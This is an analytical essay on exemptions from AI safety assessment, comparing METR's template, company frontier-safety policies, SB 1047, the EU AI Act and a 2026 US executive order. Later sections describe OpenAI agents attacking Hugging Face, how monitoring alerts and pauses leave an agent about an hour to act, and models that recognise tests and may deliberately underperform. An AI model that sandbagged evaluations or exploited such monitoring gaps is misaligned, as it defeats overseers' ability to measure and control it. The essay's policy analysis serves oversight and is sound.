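METR suggests counting a risk as catastrophic if it could cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars of damage.

The template names example tests but leaves the maximum scores blank. To help the developer choose them, it lists the scores of well-known models and, where available, of human experts. The first four tests in the table set the general threshold, and the other four cover the hazards.

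| Test | Subject | Reference scores |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | o1 91.8%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 88.3%, GPT-4o 85.7% |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | o1 42.6%, GPT-4o 39.0%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 28.9%, o1-mini 7.6% |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | GPT-4o 76.6%, Grok 2 76.1% |
| HumanEval | Short programming tasks | GPT-4o 91.0% |
| ProtocolQA | Laboratory procedures | Human expert 79%, o1-preview 73.1%, GPT-4o 57.4% |
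| BioLP-Bench | Mistakes in laboratory procedures | Average expert 38.4%, o1 33%, GPT-4o 20% |
| eyeballvul | Security flaws in software | Claude 3 Opus 14.1%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 13.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming contest problems | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 48.8% |

To be exempt, a model has to stay below the limit on every test, because a single test can miss a model's strengths. OpenAI built o1-mini to be good at mathematics and programming, but it scored only 7.6% on SimpleQA, probably because small models remember fewer facts. A developer who relied on SimpleQA alone would have exempted it.

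The blanks are hard to fill in. The limits should be below the best scores of early 2024, but OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 and the full o1 in December, so limits set just under o1's scores would be well above the intended level. On eyeballvul, the better of the two listed models scored only 14.1%, so a limit "significantly below" that would be only a few points above zero. The older Claude 3 Opus also beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet on eyeballvul, though Sonnet was stronger on most other tests, so a low eyeballvul score may be weak evidence of how capable a model is.

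Whether a model is exempt can also depend on the testing method. On ProtocolQA, the two models' scores come from asking each question 32 times and taking the most common answer. If a developer set the limit at 45%, and its model scored 42% with one answer per question but 48% with the most common of 32 answers, the model would be exempt only under the weaker, single-answer method. METR lets developers use such techniques "where appropriate" and specifically asks for serious elicitation only if they include tests of agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks. An envelope should require developers to use the same method as the reference scores, or a stronger one.

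All three conditions are about the model, so a company could connect an exempt model to the internet, run a million copies of it or publish its weights without losing the exemption. Such an exemption is reasonable only if the model is too weak to cause severe harm in any setting. The developer therefore has to leave a large enough margin when it fills in the blanks.

The exemption ends as soon as any condition fails. A designated employee or team then notifies the chief executive, an outside auditor and the rest of the company, and the developer must test the model for dangerous capabilities. Testers check whether the model can do tasks it would have to manage before it could do something dangerous, and they try as hard to make it succeed as a malicious actor with the weights might. They repeat this evaluation for any model trained with at least four times the effective compute of the last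 one evaluated, and at least every six months because prompting and tools improve.

Exempt models have no such schedule, although the template includes a general promise to evaluate models after deployment. If customers kept improving an exempt model for two years, it could exceed the envelope's limits without anyone measuring it.

METR also wants developers to forecast how much compute would take their models over the limits. If scores rise by 5 percentage points with every doubling of compute, a developer whose model scores 30% can double its compute twice before the model reaches a limit of 40%. The forecast gives the developer time to prepare for a full analysis.

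The developer can change the limits, but a committee has to approve the change at least two weeks in advance. The public learns of the change only when it takes effect. A company whose model scored 41% against a limit of 40% could therefore raise the limit to 45% before outsiders could object, although the public changelog would show the increase.

### Scores from 2024 as limits in late 2026

Frontier models have become much more capable since METR chose these scores. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) said that even without safeguards, the company's most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology and cybersecurity. In November 2026, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol had both reached its highest level, Critical, for cybersecurity, and the level below, High, for biological and chemical capabilities (quoted by the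 blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

The early 2024 limits are therefore still cautious. If OpenAI was right about its models in 2025, weaker models probably won't cause severe harm either, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. But a developer could update the template to "behind the frontier of early 2026" and mistakenly believe it has kept the same rule, when being behind the frontier was evidence of safety only as long as the frontier itself was safe.

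A fixed time lag has the same flaw. About 19 months passed between OpenAI's statement and its assessment of GPT-6.2. A developer 19 months behind OpenAI in November 2026 would have had models that OpenAI considered incapable of severe harm. By June 2028, the same lag would allow models as capable as GPT-6.2.

Keeping the 2024 scores wastes effort on harmless models, but that is a less serious error than exempting a dangerous one. Many small, cheap models can probably beat some of the scores by now, and the template would require full analysis of every such model. Public test questions also end up in training data, which can raise a model's score without making it more capable.

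A more serious problem would be if a low score no longer indicated the same weaknesses as it did in 2024. Models with mediocre exam results then were usually also bad at long tasks that required tools. Developers have since trained models for such tasks, so a 2026 model might score below the 2024 thresholds on MMLU and SimpleQA but still be useful to a hacker. The hazard tests should catch some of these models, but none of the four in the table requires a model to complete a long task with tools. METR suggests tests that do, such as Cybench for hacking and RE-Bench for AI research, but only as alternatives. A developer who fills in the template today should probably use them as well as the tests in the table.

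### First-stage screens at Magic, G42 and Microsoft

Some companies have adopted screens of their own. METR's survey, updated in December 2025, quotes the policies of twelve developers. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, has the simplest screen. If one of its models exceeds 50% on LiveCodeBench at the end of a training run, Magic must add a full system of dangerous-capability tests to its policy before it releases the model or develops it much further. If the tests aren't ready when a model passes the limit, Magic must halt development until they are.

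Magic's limit of 50% on LiveCodeBench is easy to check because it is a single number. But it is slightly above the 48.8% that METR lists for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and METR's template asks for limits significantly below its reference scores. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because LiveCodeBench keeps adding problems and the 48.8% is for problems from April and May 2024. If later problems are harder, a 50% limit exempts more capable models than it used to. Magic's policy should therefore specify which problems count.

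Magic also lists biological weapons as a potential threat, but a programming score is a poor measure of a model's knowledge of viruses. This may not matter much for a company that trains its models mainly on code. If other developers copied the rule, it could exempt a model with little programming skill and extensive biological knowledge.

G42, a technology group based in Abu Dhabi, compares its models with a reference model from outside the company. Its policy presumes that a G42 model lacks a dangerous capability if it scores lower on relevant public tests than a model that another organisation has found to be "definitively below" the capability threshold. This is the better kind of reference, because the outside model passed because it lacked the capability, not because it had safeguards. But G42 has to rely on the other organisation's evaluation and find a reference that is still below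 the threshold. GPT-6.2 couldn't be the reference for biology or hacking, the two areas that G42 monitors, so the company would have to use an older or weaker model.

Microsoft's policy has two stages. It screens models during the first phase of training, after that phase and before deployment, then again at least every six months. Only a model with "frontier capabilities" goes on to a deeper assessment, which rates each risk as low, medium, high or critical. A model exempted from the deeper assessment must therefore be screened again within six months, whereas Magic's trigger has no such time limit. But a screen for general ability could miss small models trained on specialised biological data.

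Microsoft's definition of low risk for weapons could also cause problems, because it covers models that don't respond to questions about weapons as well as models that answer with publicly available information. A model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent may still be capable of explaining it. Microsoft partly addresses this by promising to fine-tune models and give them tools during evaluation.

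### New versions of tested models

Developers update their models often, so they also need to decide when an update calls for a new assessment. METR's survey quotes a range of rules for this:

| Policy | What calls for a new assessment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (since replaced) | Four times the effective compute, or six months of accumulated improvements |
| Naver | Three months, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold |
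| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | "Meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance" |
| Amazon | A major update that could "meaningfully enhance underlying capabilities" |

Anthropic's rule resembled an envelope more than the others did. The company first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had comprehensively assessed. If it wasn't, the rule was that "no further testing is necessary", although a designated officer could still order a full assessment. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026.

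The rule kept many small steps from adding up to a large unassessed change, because Anthropic always compared a model with the last one it had fully assessed. The rule also covered existing models, so even an unchanged model needed attention after six months.

For steady progress, the time limit mattered more than the compute limit. A fourfold increase in six months is equivalent to 16-fold in a year, so if effective compute grew more slowly than that, the six months would run out first. Naver's limit of sixfold in three months is equivalent to almost 1,300-fold in a year, so the three months will nearly always run out first. The compute limits mainly matter for sudden jumps, such as when a company finishes a much larger training run.

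Anthropic's rule was weak because it let a model approach both limits at once without a full assessment. Suppose a new model has 3.5 times the effective compute of the last one assessed, and five months of better prompts and tools have the effect of another threefold increase. The combined increase is 10.5-fold, but the model is within both limits. DOE's sum for mixtures of radioactive substances would give 3.5/4 + 5/6, or about 1.7, which exceeds 1, so the model would need a full assessment. Anthropic counted months because it had no metric for the effect of these improvements. That is a fair reason to use a time limit, but not to treat the two limits separately.

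Google DeepMind assesses each new frontier model before its first external release. Later versions need another assessment only if automated tests and other evaluations show meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. The rule doesn't define "meaningful" or "material" numerically, so an outsider can't check whether the company applied it correctly. According to the external reviewers of its scheming safety case, the company also assumes between tests that if a model is below its alert thresholds, its successors are too.

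DeepMind's duty to reassess a model ends when the company retires it or deploys a more capable one. A full analysis of the newer model will often cover what the older one could do. But if the older model has weaker filters or runs with broader permissions, that analysis doesn't show that the older model is safe. Customers may keep using the older model for years after DeepMind stops reassessing it.

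### What OpenAI's 2025 framework leaves out

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework applies to any new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold whose risks the company's existing safeguards don't address. It exempts all other deployments. But someone has to judge what is plausible before any testing. In doubtful cases, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's leaders, decides.

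The framework also covers significant changes to how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it or releasing its weights. METR's template lacks this kind of exit condition on deployment settings. Under this rule, giving the parcel assistant described earlier an open browser would probably require another review if the browser counted as a significant new feature and made the earlier reports out of date.

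OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model before release. For each test, it sets in advance a score at which a model may have a dangerous capability. If a model stays below these scores, the Safety Advisory Group can recommend "no further action", which exempts the model from the most expensive part of the analysis. Otherwise the group can ask for a closer study, for example by outside experts or in a biology laboratory. OpenAI treats the result of any one-time elicitation attempt as a lower bound on a model's abilities, so the scores have to be low enough to allow for abilities that testers failed to elicit.

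A footnote contains a broader exemption. If OpenAI has found that a model does not reach the High threshold, versions that it distils, fine-tunes or quantizes from that model "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures", unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. Distillation trains one model, usually a smaller one, to imitate another, and quantization stores a model's weights less precisely so that it needs fewer computing resources. Distilled and quantized models are usually no more capable than the original, so exempting them seems reasonable. Fine-tuning is different because it can add knowledge, and a model fine-tuned on virology papers may be much better at virology than the one OpenAI tested.

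Even quantization can change the risk if it makes a model cheaper to run. Suppose an attack succeeds in 5% of independent attempts and the quantized version costs a quarter as much to run. The same budget then pays for four attempts, and the chance that at least one succeeds rises from 5% to about 19%. Comparing test scores would not reveal this change, but checking against an envelope that limits the number of uses would.

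OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices with biological and chemical weapons to the help available from 2021 tools, so the threshold doesn't rise as ordinary chatbots improve. But if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable protection, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, provided that it says so publicly, judges that overall risk doesn't meaningfully increase, and remains more protective than the competitor. An envelope with a similar clause would need a limit on how far it could widen, because a series of careless releases by other developers could otherwise keep expanding it.

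OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also covers only some kinds of harm. OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks most closely and handles it through other policies. A model below every threshold has therefore passed only the framework's assessments for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

### OpenAI's legal framework of May 2026

OpenAI (2026) published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May to explain how it meets new laws in California and the European Union, and kept the Preparedness Framework in use. The new framework sets a much lower threshold for severe harm of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The financial threshold in the Preparedness Framework is at least a hundred times higher. A model that is safe by the older definition could easily be dangerous by the newer one, so anyone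 who reads that OpenAI has cleared a model needs to know which framework it used.

The company promises to decide every six months whether its most capable models need an updated safety report under the EU rules. It will not consider an update necessary in three cases:

- the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month
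- the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's code of practice

In each case OpenAI skips updating a document, but it may still run lighter tests, for instance when it releases a new version or suspects that the risks have changed.

The exemption for a planned release has little to do with safety, because the old model is just as risky whether or not a successor is due in three weeks. The exemption saves OpenAI from writing a report that the next model's report will soon replace, but releases can be delayed. In 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The exemption should lapse if the new model hasn't been released within the month.

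The framework handles uncertainty better. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a capability threshold without direct evidence that it had, because the company could not rule it out. OpenAI also documents its reasons for accepting a model's risks, including foreseeable conditions under which those reasons might no longer hold. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming case had asked for such exit conditions. These conditions would be more useful to outsiders if OpenAI published them for each model in a checkable form.

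### Monitoring from Sol upward

OpenAI tightened its rules for research after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had mainly monitored internal deployments and training runs that it considered especially risky, and had not monitored every training run or use of a model with tools. From August, OpenAI required monitoring whenever a model "of Sol capability or higher" used tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. It required monitoring of every use of the more capable Astra with tools.

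The rule works like an envelope for a single safeguard, with one named model, Sol, as the limit. Models weaker than Sol don't need this monitoring, even if they use tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models, so the exemption would save about $2 million for a research project that spent $10 million on running models.

Using a model's name as a limit is convenient for staff who already know the model, but OpenAI's post gives no test for deciding whether another model has "Sol capability". A new model could be better than Sol at programming and worse at biology. By November the name was also ambiguous, because it could refer to GPT-6.2 Sol, a newer model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. If staff used the newer Sol as the limit, they could exempt models that the August rule covered. A limit based on a reference model should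 specify the exact version and the comparison tests.

Monitoring also takes time. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its system notices suspicious activity. For likely violations of important security boundaries, staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. If both steps took the full time, an agent could keep working for an hour. An envelope that relied on monitoring would therefore have to limit the harm an agent could do in an hour, for example by restricting what it can delete or send.

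### Reviews between stages

OpenAI has since moved further away from exemptions for its strongest models. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI described that as an aspiration because new abilities are hard to predict.

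OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes one review that a model needs to move from research to internal deployment, where employees use it for practical work, and another that it needs to move to external deployment. During research, OpenAI keeps frontier models off the live internet and relies heavily on isolation and monitoring. When more people and systems can use a model, OpenAI relies more on the model's own behaviour and on controls in the surrounding software.

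These reviews don't cover every change of setting, because a released model can gain new tools many times without moving to a new stage. If the retailer added a browser to its parcel assistant, the change would go unreviewed unless it fell under the 2025 framework's rule on significant changes or a rule of the retailer's own.

Such limits can separate two models released together, as happened with GPT-6.2. OpenAI found that Astra had reached the High threshold for AI self-improvement but Sol had not. Under the 2025 framework, reaching that threshold requires stronger security for the model's weights. Sol needed the same security anyway because of its biological and hacking abilities, so being below the threshold probably spared OpenAI little security work. An exemption for one hazard is more useful if the other hazards don't require the same safeguards.

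### Numerical limits without a promise of elicitation

Of the twelve policies in METR's survey, nine set capability thresholds, nine state when or how often the company will evaluate its models, and seven commit to full elicitation. An exemption for models with low scores needs all three elements, and seven companies' policies include them: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42, Microsoft and Amazon. This is a generous count, because METR recorded whether a policy included an element, not whether the company carried it out well.

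Magic and xAI set capability thresholds but do not commit to eliciting their models' full capabilities in tests. According to METR, their policies also rely more heavily on numerical benchmarks than other companies' policies do. The limits that outsiders could most easily check therefore depend on scores that the companies have not promised to maximize. If a Magic model scored 46% with a plain prompt and 54% with better software around it, the company could stay below its 50% trigger by testing with the plain prompt.

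Elicitation may also be getting harder. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and thezvi expects test results to become more misleading over time. A model that recognises a test could deliberately underperform. The sensible response in OpenAI's 2025 framework is to use a testing method that overcomes this or to assume a conservative upper bound for the score. Weak models are less likely to underperform deliberately without being told to, which is another reason to keep an envelope far from the frontier.

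## Exemptions in AI law

A company can't rewrite a legal exemption as it can its own safety policy, and it may face a penalty for falsely claiming an exemption. In 2024 California legislators drafted an exemption much like a deployment envelope, then deleted it. The European Union exempts models below a compute limit from its rules on severe risk, and sets lighter requirements for models that resemble one already shown to be safe. A US executive order of June 2026 uses a classified test to identify models with advanced hacking abilities, but developers can choose whether to cooperate.

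### The limited duty exemption in SB 1047

State senators Wiener, Roth and Stern proposed safety duties for developers of "covered" models in the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047. The April 2024 version covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, or enough that they could be expected to match a model trained with that much compute in 2024.

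Before training a covered model, the developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a protocol for testing it. Before release, the developer had to add safeguards against misuse. A senior officer had to certify compliance every year.

A developer could avoid nearly all of this with a "limited duty exemption". To qualify, it had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. A capability was hazardous if it made one of these harms significantly easier to cause:

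- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- at least $500 million of damage by a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a person
- other threats of comparable severity

The developer had to leave a safety margin and allow for later modifications, including further training, new tools, the removal of safeguards and integration with other software. The exemption set no limits on the deployment setting, but this was less of a weakness than in METR's template, because a developer who applied the test properly had already assumed that someone would give the model tools and remove its refusals.

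The bill didn't specify the size of the margin or how much modification to allow for. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes counting only modifications that use less than 25% additional compute and money, with methods that researchers develop within the next two years. This time limit would make the test easier to apply, but people may use a model for much longer than two years.

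The exemption in California's SB 1047 began as a requirement. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the March version of the bill required every developer of a covered model to assess, before training, whether it could make a "positive safety determination." The April version renamed the determination and made it optional.

### Qualifying by comparison or by testing

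A developer could claim the exemption before training if it expected the model to score lower than a suitable reference model on all relevant benchmarks and to have no greater general capability. The reference could be either a model that was too small to be covered and "manifestly" lacked hazardous capabilities, or a model that already had the exemption. A developer without a suitable reference could train its model under the full safeguards, then test it and claim the exemption.

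*Thoughts on SB 1047* predicted that perhaps three organisations at a time would have to do the tests, while everyone else could point to a stronger exempt model. It also predicted that developers would use the exemption often, because the first models above 10²⁶ operations would probably be harmless.

Each new model had to be weaker than its reference, so capabilities could not rise over a long chain of comparisons, as they can under a rule that allows small increases. But every exemption in the chain depended on the first model's tests. Suppose model A scores 100 on some measure of hacking ability, and models B and C, which score 90 and 80, are exempt because they are weaker than A. If models are found to be hazardous at scores of 95 and above, A should lose its exemption, and B and C lose their reference even though both are harmless. If the threshold is 85 instead, B is dangerous too.

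*Thoughts on SB 1047* raises the question of what would happen to the second developer if a court struck down the first developer's exemption, but does not answer it. A law could give the second developer a fixed period to test its own model or find another reference. The law would also need a register of which exemptions depend on which, so that the affected developers could be notified.

The same post raises the concern that "all benchmarks" is too strict. Suppose there are 10 benchmarks, and a weaker model has a 10% chance of beating the reference by luck on each. If the results are independent, the weaker model has about a 65% chance of beating the reference on at least one benchmark and so failing to qualify. Averaging the scores would fix this but could hide a single dangerous skill, so it would be better to allow for measurement error on each benchmark.

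### What a wrong claim would have cost

The developer had to certify the basis for its exemption under penalty of perjury and send the certificate to a new state regulator, the Frontier Model Division. Perjury covers only knowingly false statements, not honest mistakes. A developer that made a mistake in good faith before training still counted as compliant if it reported the mistake within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the full duties.

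When a mistake came to light later, the exemption was considered unreasonable if the developer had ignored a foreseeable risk or a foreseeable weakness in its tests. A weakness counted as foreseeable if, by the time of release, another developer of a comparable model or one of several official and standard-setting bodies had identified it. For example, the exemption was reasonable if the developer had been misled by a new kind of sandbagging that none of them had identified, but not if a second developer was misled the same way after the first had identified it.

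This is a fair way to assign blame, but it doesn't protect the public from an exempt model that later becomes dangerous. If, a year after release, researchers found a way to double the model's hacking score, the exemption would still have been reasonable when the developer claimed it. The bill required developers to re-evaluate models and safeguards periodically, but it set no schedule and didn't make a bad result grounds for ending the exemption. Developers of exempt models still had to report certain incidents within 72 hours, such as a model acting on its own in a way that made a hazardous capability more likely to be used.

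The state's attorney general could seek a civil penalty of up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. For a model that cost $100 million, the first penalty could reach $10 million. If a full analysis costs $800,000, which is ten times the assumed wage bill for the outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case, a developer that skips it to save money loses on average once the chance of the full penalty is above 8%. Courts could also award damages, which would matter more than the penalty after a disaster, since $10 million is 2% of the smallest financial loss that the bill counted as hazardous.

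### Why the exemption was removed

The senators first softened the exemption. According to thezvi's *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, developers now had to provide "reasonable assurance" that a model was not hazardous, and the new text specified that this did not mean certainty.

They also changed the baseline for deciding whether a model made a harm easier to cause. The April text compared an attacker who had a covered model with one who had none. The new text compared an attacker who had a covered model with one who could use any exempt model. thezvi welcomed this, because under the old comparison a model could look hazardous merely for being as useful as other models of its size. But the new baseline could rise over time, since each exempt model could make an attack slightly easier than the previous one.

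In June 2024 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed removing the exemption altogether. Its analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), quotes the California Chamber of Commerce, which objected that developers had to judge a model before it existed. The Chamber argued that this left them in a "perpetual catch-22", because they couldn't know whether a model was hazardous without training it, and couldn't train it without knowing.

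The Chamber was wrong about the second half, because the bill let developers train a model under safeguards and test it afterwards. But a company at the frontier would have had to build those safeguards for a model that might well turn out to be harmless. Companies behind the frontier could use the comparison, but they had to forecast how well their model would score after training.

The committee saw little sense in fully exempting some models above the compute threshold, because the bill assumed that such models were inherently risky. But the committee conceded in the same analysis that models trained with 10²⁶ operations "may end up being completely harmless", and the exemption would have been useful for exactly the harmless ones.

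The committee wanted the Frontier Model Division to update the compute threshold starting in 2027, rather than have exemptions for individual models. An updated threshold is simpler to apply and removes the developer's incentive to report a low score. It is also less precise, because raising it exempts every model below the new figure, tested or not.

Some supporters of the bill regretted the removal of the exemption, which the Chamber had attacked although no other clause would have saved its members as much work. *Thoughts on SB 1047* had raised the concern that developers would claim exemptions after poor testing, but argued that removing them probably made compliance notably more expensive without improving safety. thezvi also thought the exemption had spared harmless models well. After the amendment, every developer of a covered model had to assess its risks. Developers could still argue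 after training that a model was too weak to be dangerous, but those behind the frontier could no longer skip the duties in advance.

The June amendments also limited the bill to models whose training compute cost over $100 million. thezvi expected 10²⁶ operations to cost less than that within the year, and cites an estimate of $70 million. At that price, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations, so the dollar figure determines which models are exempt, and the amount of exempt compute rises as chips get cheaper. As algorithms improve, any fixed compute limit exempts more capable models, and a fixed dollar limit does so faster. The advantage of a dollar limit is that small companies can easily tell that the law doesn't apply to them.

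SB 1047 never became law, and its entry in the AGORA database of AI legislation, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), lists it as defunct. The objection about timing is easy to resolve by granting exemptions only after training and requiring modest security until then. The committee's other objection is harder to answer because it reflects doubt that anyone can show a very large model is harmless.

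### Europe's compute limit

The EU's AI Act sets two thresholds for training compute. According to BCLP's *Racing Towards the August 2025 EU AI Act Compliance Deadline* (2025), a law firm's summary, a model that can generate language, images or video counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations. If training took more than 10²⁵, regulators presume that the model poses "systemic risk", the EU's term for severe harm on a large scale.

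A company with a general-purpose model trained with less than 10²⁵ floating-point operations still has to document it, summarise its training data and have a copyright policy. The rules on assessing systemic risk apply only to models in the higher class. The compute limit therefore works much like a deployment envelope with one dimension. The limit is the same whether the model answers questions about parcels or runs code with access to a bank's servers.

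The EU's limit of 10²⁵ operations may be too generous. With the earlier example figures, the formula for a compute limit valid for one year gives about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a third as many.

Besides compute, the European Commission, the EU's executive, considers whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of "the most advanced models". The legal blog Technology's Legal Edge says this standard is deliberately broad and leaves the Commission a lot of leeway. That leeway helps it deal with a small but dangerous model, but makes the Commission's decisions harder to predict. If the Commission applied the phrase literally, a model could stop counting as advanced once better ones appeared, even though it was as dangerous as before.

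### Lighter checks for models above the limit

Companies can show how their models with systemic risk comply with the law by signing the EU's code of practice, but following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market. Between full assessments, companies run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, at points they choose and justify.

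A company can define these trigger points by elapsed time, training compute, stage of development, who has access, how much computation the model uses when it runs, or what the model can affect. For example, a developer could run an evaluation every three months and whenever the model gets a new tool. If the results are worrying, the company has to extend the assessment or do a full one. The code gives more weight to changes of setting than most company policies do, but each company chooses its own trigger points.

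The code often requires companies to use methods that are at least state of the art, but it also allows simpler ones if these can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk. This could save a lot of work for a weak model. For example, if a model can't solve even the easiest hacking exercises with strong elicitation, an elaborate simulation of an attack on a power grid would add little.

Small and medium-sized companies may be excused from some reporting. This exemption is based on what a company can afford rather than on risk, and a small company can fine-tune a dangerous model as easily as a large one.

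### Similarly safe or safer models

The code reduces several duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Campos gives the example of a company that trains Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku at the same time. If the company can show that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet and Haiku, it has very little left to do for those two models.

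If Opus passed because of its filters, the company would still need evidence that the filters work equally well on Haiku. An analysis of the strongest model's underlying capabilities should usually cover the weaker models too, unless someone has specially trained one of them in a dangerous subject.

One of the duties lifted is having qualified independent experts evaluate the model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), this duty doesn't apply if the model is already proven comparably safe, or if the company can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. But a shortage of evaluators isn't evidence that a model is safe, and demand for evaluators will probably be highest when many companies release powerful models at once. If a company can't find an evaluator, it would be safer to limit how widely it may release the model until one is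 available.

According to the wiki article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the comparison is based partly on benchmark performance. The reference model must also have already been shown to comply with the code. A company knows how it trained its own models but usually knows much less about a competitor's, so this exemption probably helps companies with several models more than newcomers with one. SB 1047 would have let a newcomer rely on a competitor's exempt model if the newcomer could be confident that its own model was weaker.

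A company may also have to publish a summary of its safety framework and risk report where this helps to reduce risk. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* lists similarly safe models as an exception. Outsiders may therefore know least about the models the company analysed least. By contrast, the FDA keeps a public list of the food packaging substances it has exempted. An EU list could name each exempt model, the reference model it was compared with and the tests used. This would take little work and let other researchers challenge a weak comparison.

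### Who answers for a modified model

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that further trains somebody else's model becomes the provider of a model, with a provider's duties, only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains.

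The original developer can't use this test. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), another law firm's summary, explains that any further training it does is part of the same model's lifecycle, so its duties continue. When another company goes over the limit, it usually has to document only its own changes. However, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* states that if the original model had systemic risk, the company takes on all the duties for models with systemic risk and must notify the Commission.

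A limit set as a fraction of a model's training compute grows with that compute. If training the original model took 6 × 10²⁵ operations, another company can use up to 2 × 10²⁵ more to modify it without becoming a provider. That is twice the compute at which the EU presumes that a model trained from scratch poses systemic risk.

Small modifications can also matter a great deal. When the California Assembly committee set a similar limit for SB 1047, it cited leaked figures, which it warned might be unreliable, suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, or short pieces of text. OpenAI had said that fine-tuning starts to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens. That is about one part in 65 million of the original training data. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety against modifications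 using up to nearly a third of the original compute.

The one-third rule is a weak limit on safety analysis, though it is a reasonable way to decide who should do the paperwork, and it spares thousands of companies that make harmless changes. Suppose a biotechnology company fine-tunes an open-weight model on virology papers, using 1% of the compute used to train it originally. The company doesn't become a provider, so the EU's rules for providers don't require it to analyse the result. The original developer has to consider foreseeable uses, but it may never learn that this version exists.

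SB 1047's rule on modified models changed twice. In the early drafts, "derivative" models were exempt from most duties. The Assembly committee noticed that a developer could copy its own model onto different hardware, call the copy a derivative and be exempt. The drafters first changed the rule so that a model fine-tuned with more than 25% of the original compute no longer counted as a derivative. The committee then replaced the percentage with a fixed limit of 3 × 10²⁵ operations. That limit is 30% of the original compute for a model trained with 10²⁶ operations but only 3% for one trained with 10²⁷, so it becomes stricter relative to the original model as models grow.

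Either kind of limit should apply to the total of all modifications since the last full analysis. Otherwise, several companies could modify the model in turn, each staying within the limit, even though their combined changes exceed it.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for testing the advanced hacking abilities of AI models. They also had to determine the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives 1 August as the deadline for this definition.

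The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an American intelligence agency, consults other officials and then decides whether a model is covered. The government may share its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order doesn't require anyone to publish the threshold. The public knows what kind of ability counts, but not which tests the agency uses or what score makes a model covered.

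Developers' participation is voluntary, so a model below the threshold is exempt only from a request that its developer could have refused. The order calls for a framework under which developers can ask whether a model in development is covered, give the government early access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" who get it next. It also rules out using this section of the order to create a mandatory licence or approval for new models.

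The government gets early access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to the trusted partners. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* describes this as access before any wider release, and reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days. Public release could come considerably later than the 30 days, because the order doesn't specify how long the partners' access lasts. If the partners had the model for three weeks, the public might get it 51 days after the government did.

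The order's terms are voluntary, but in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), the law firm Skadden suggests that developers consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days. Skadden also notes that the framework could lead to more substantial federal oversight.

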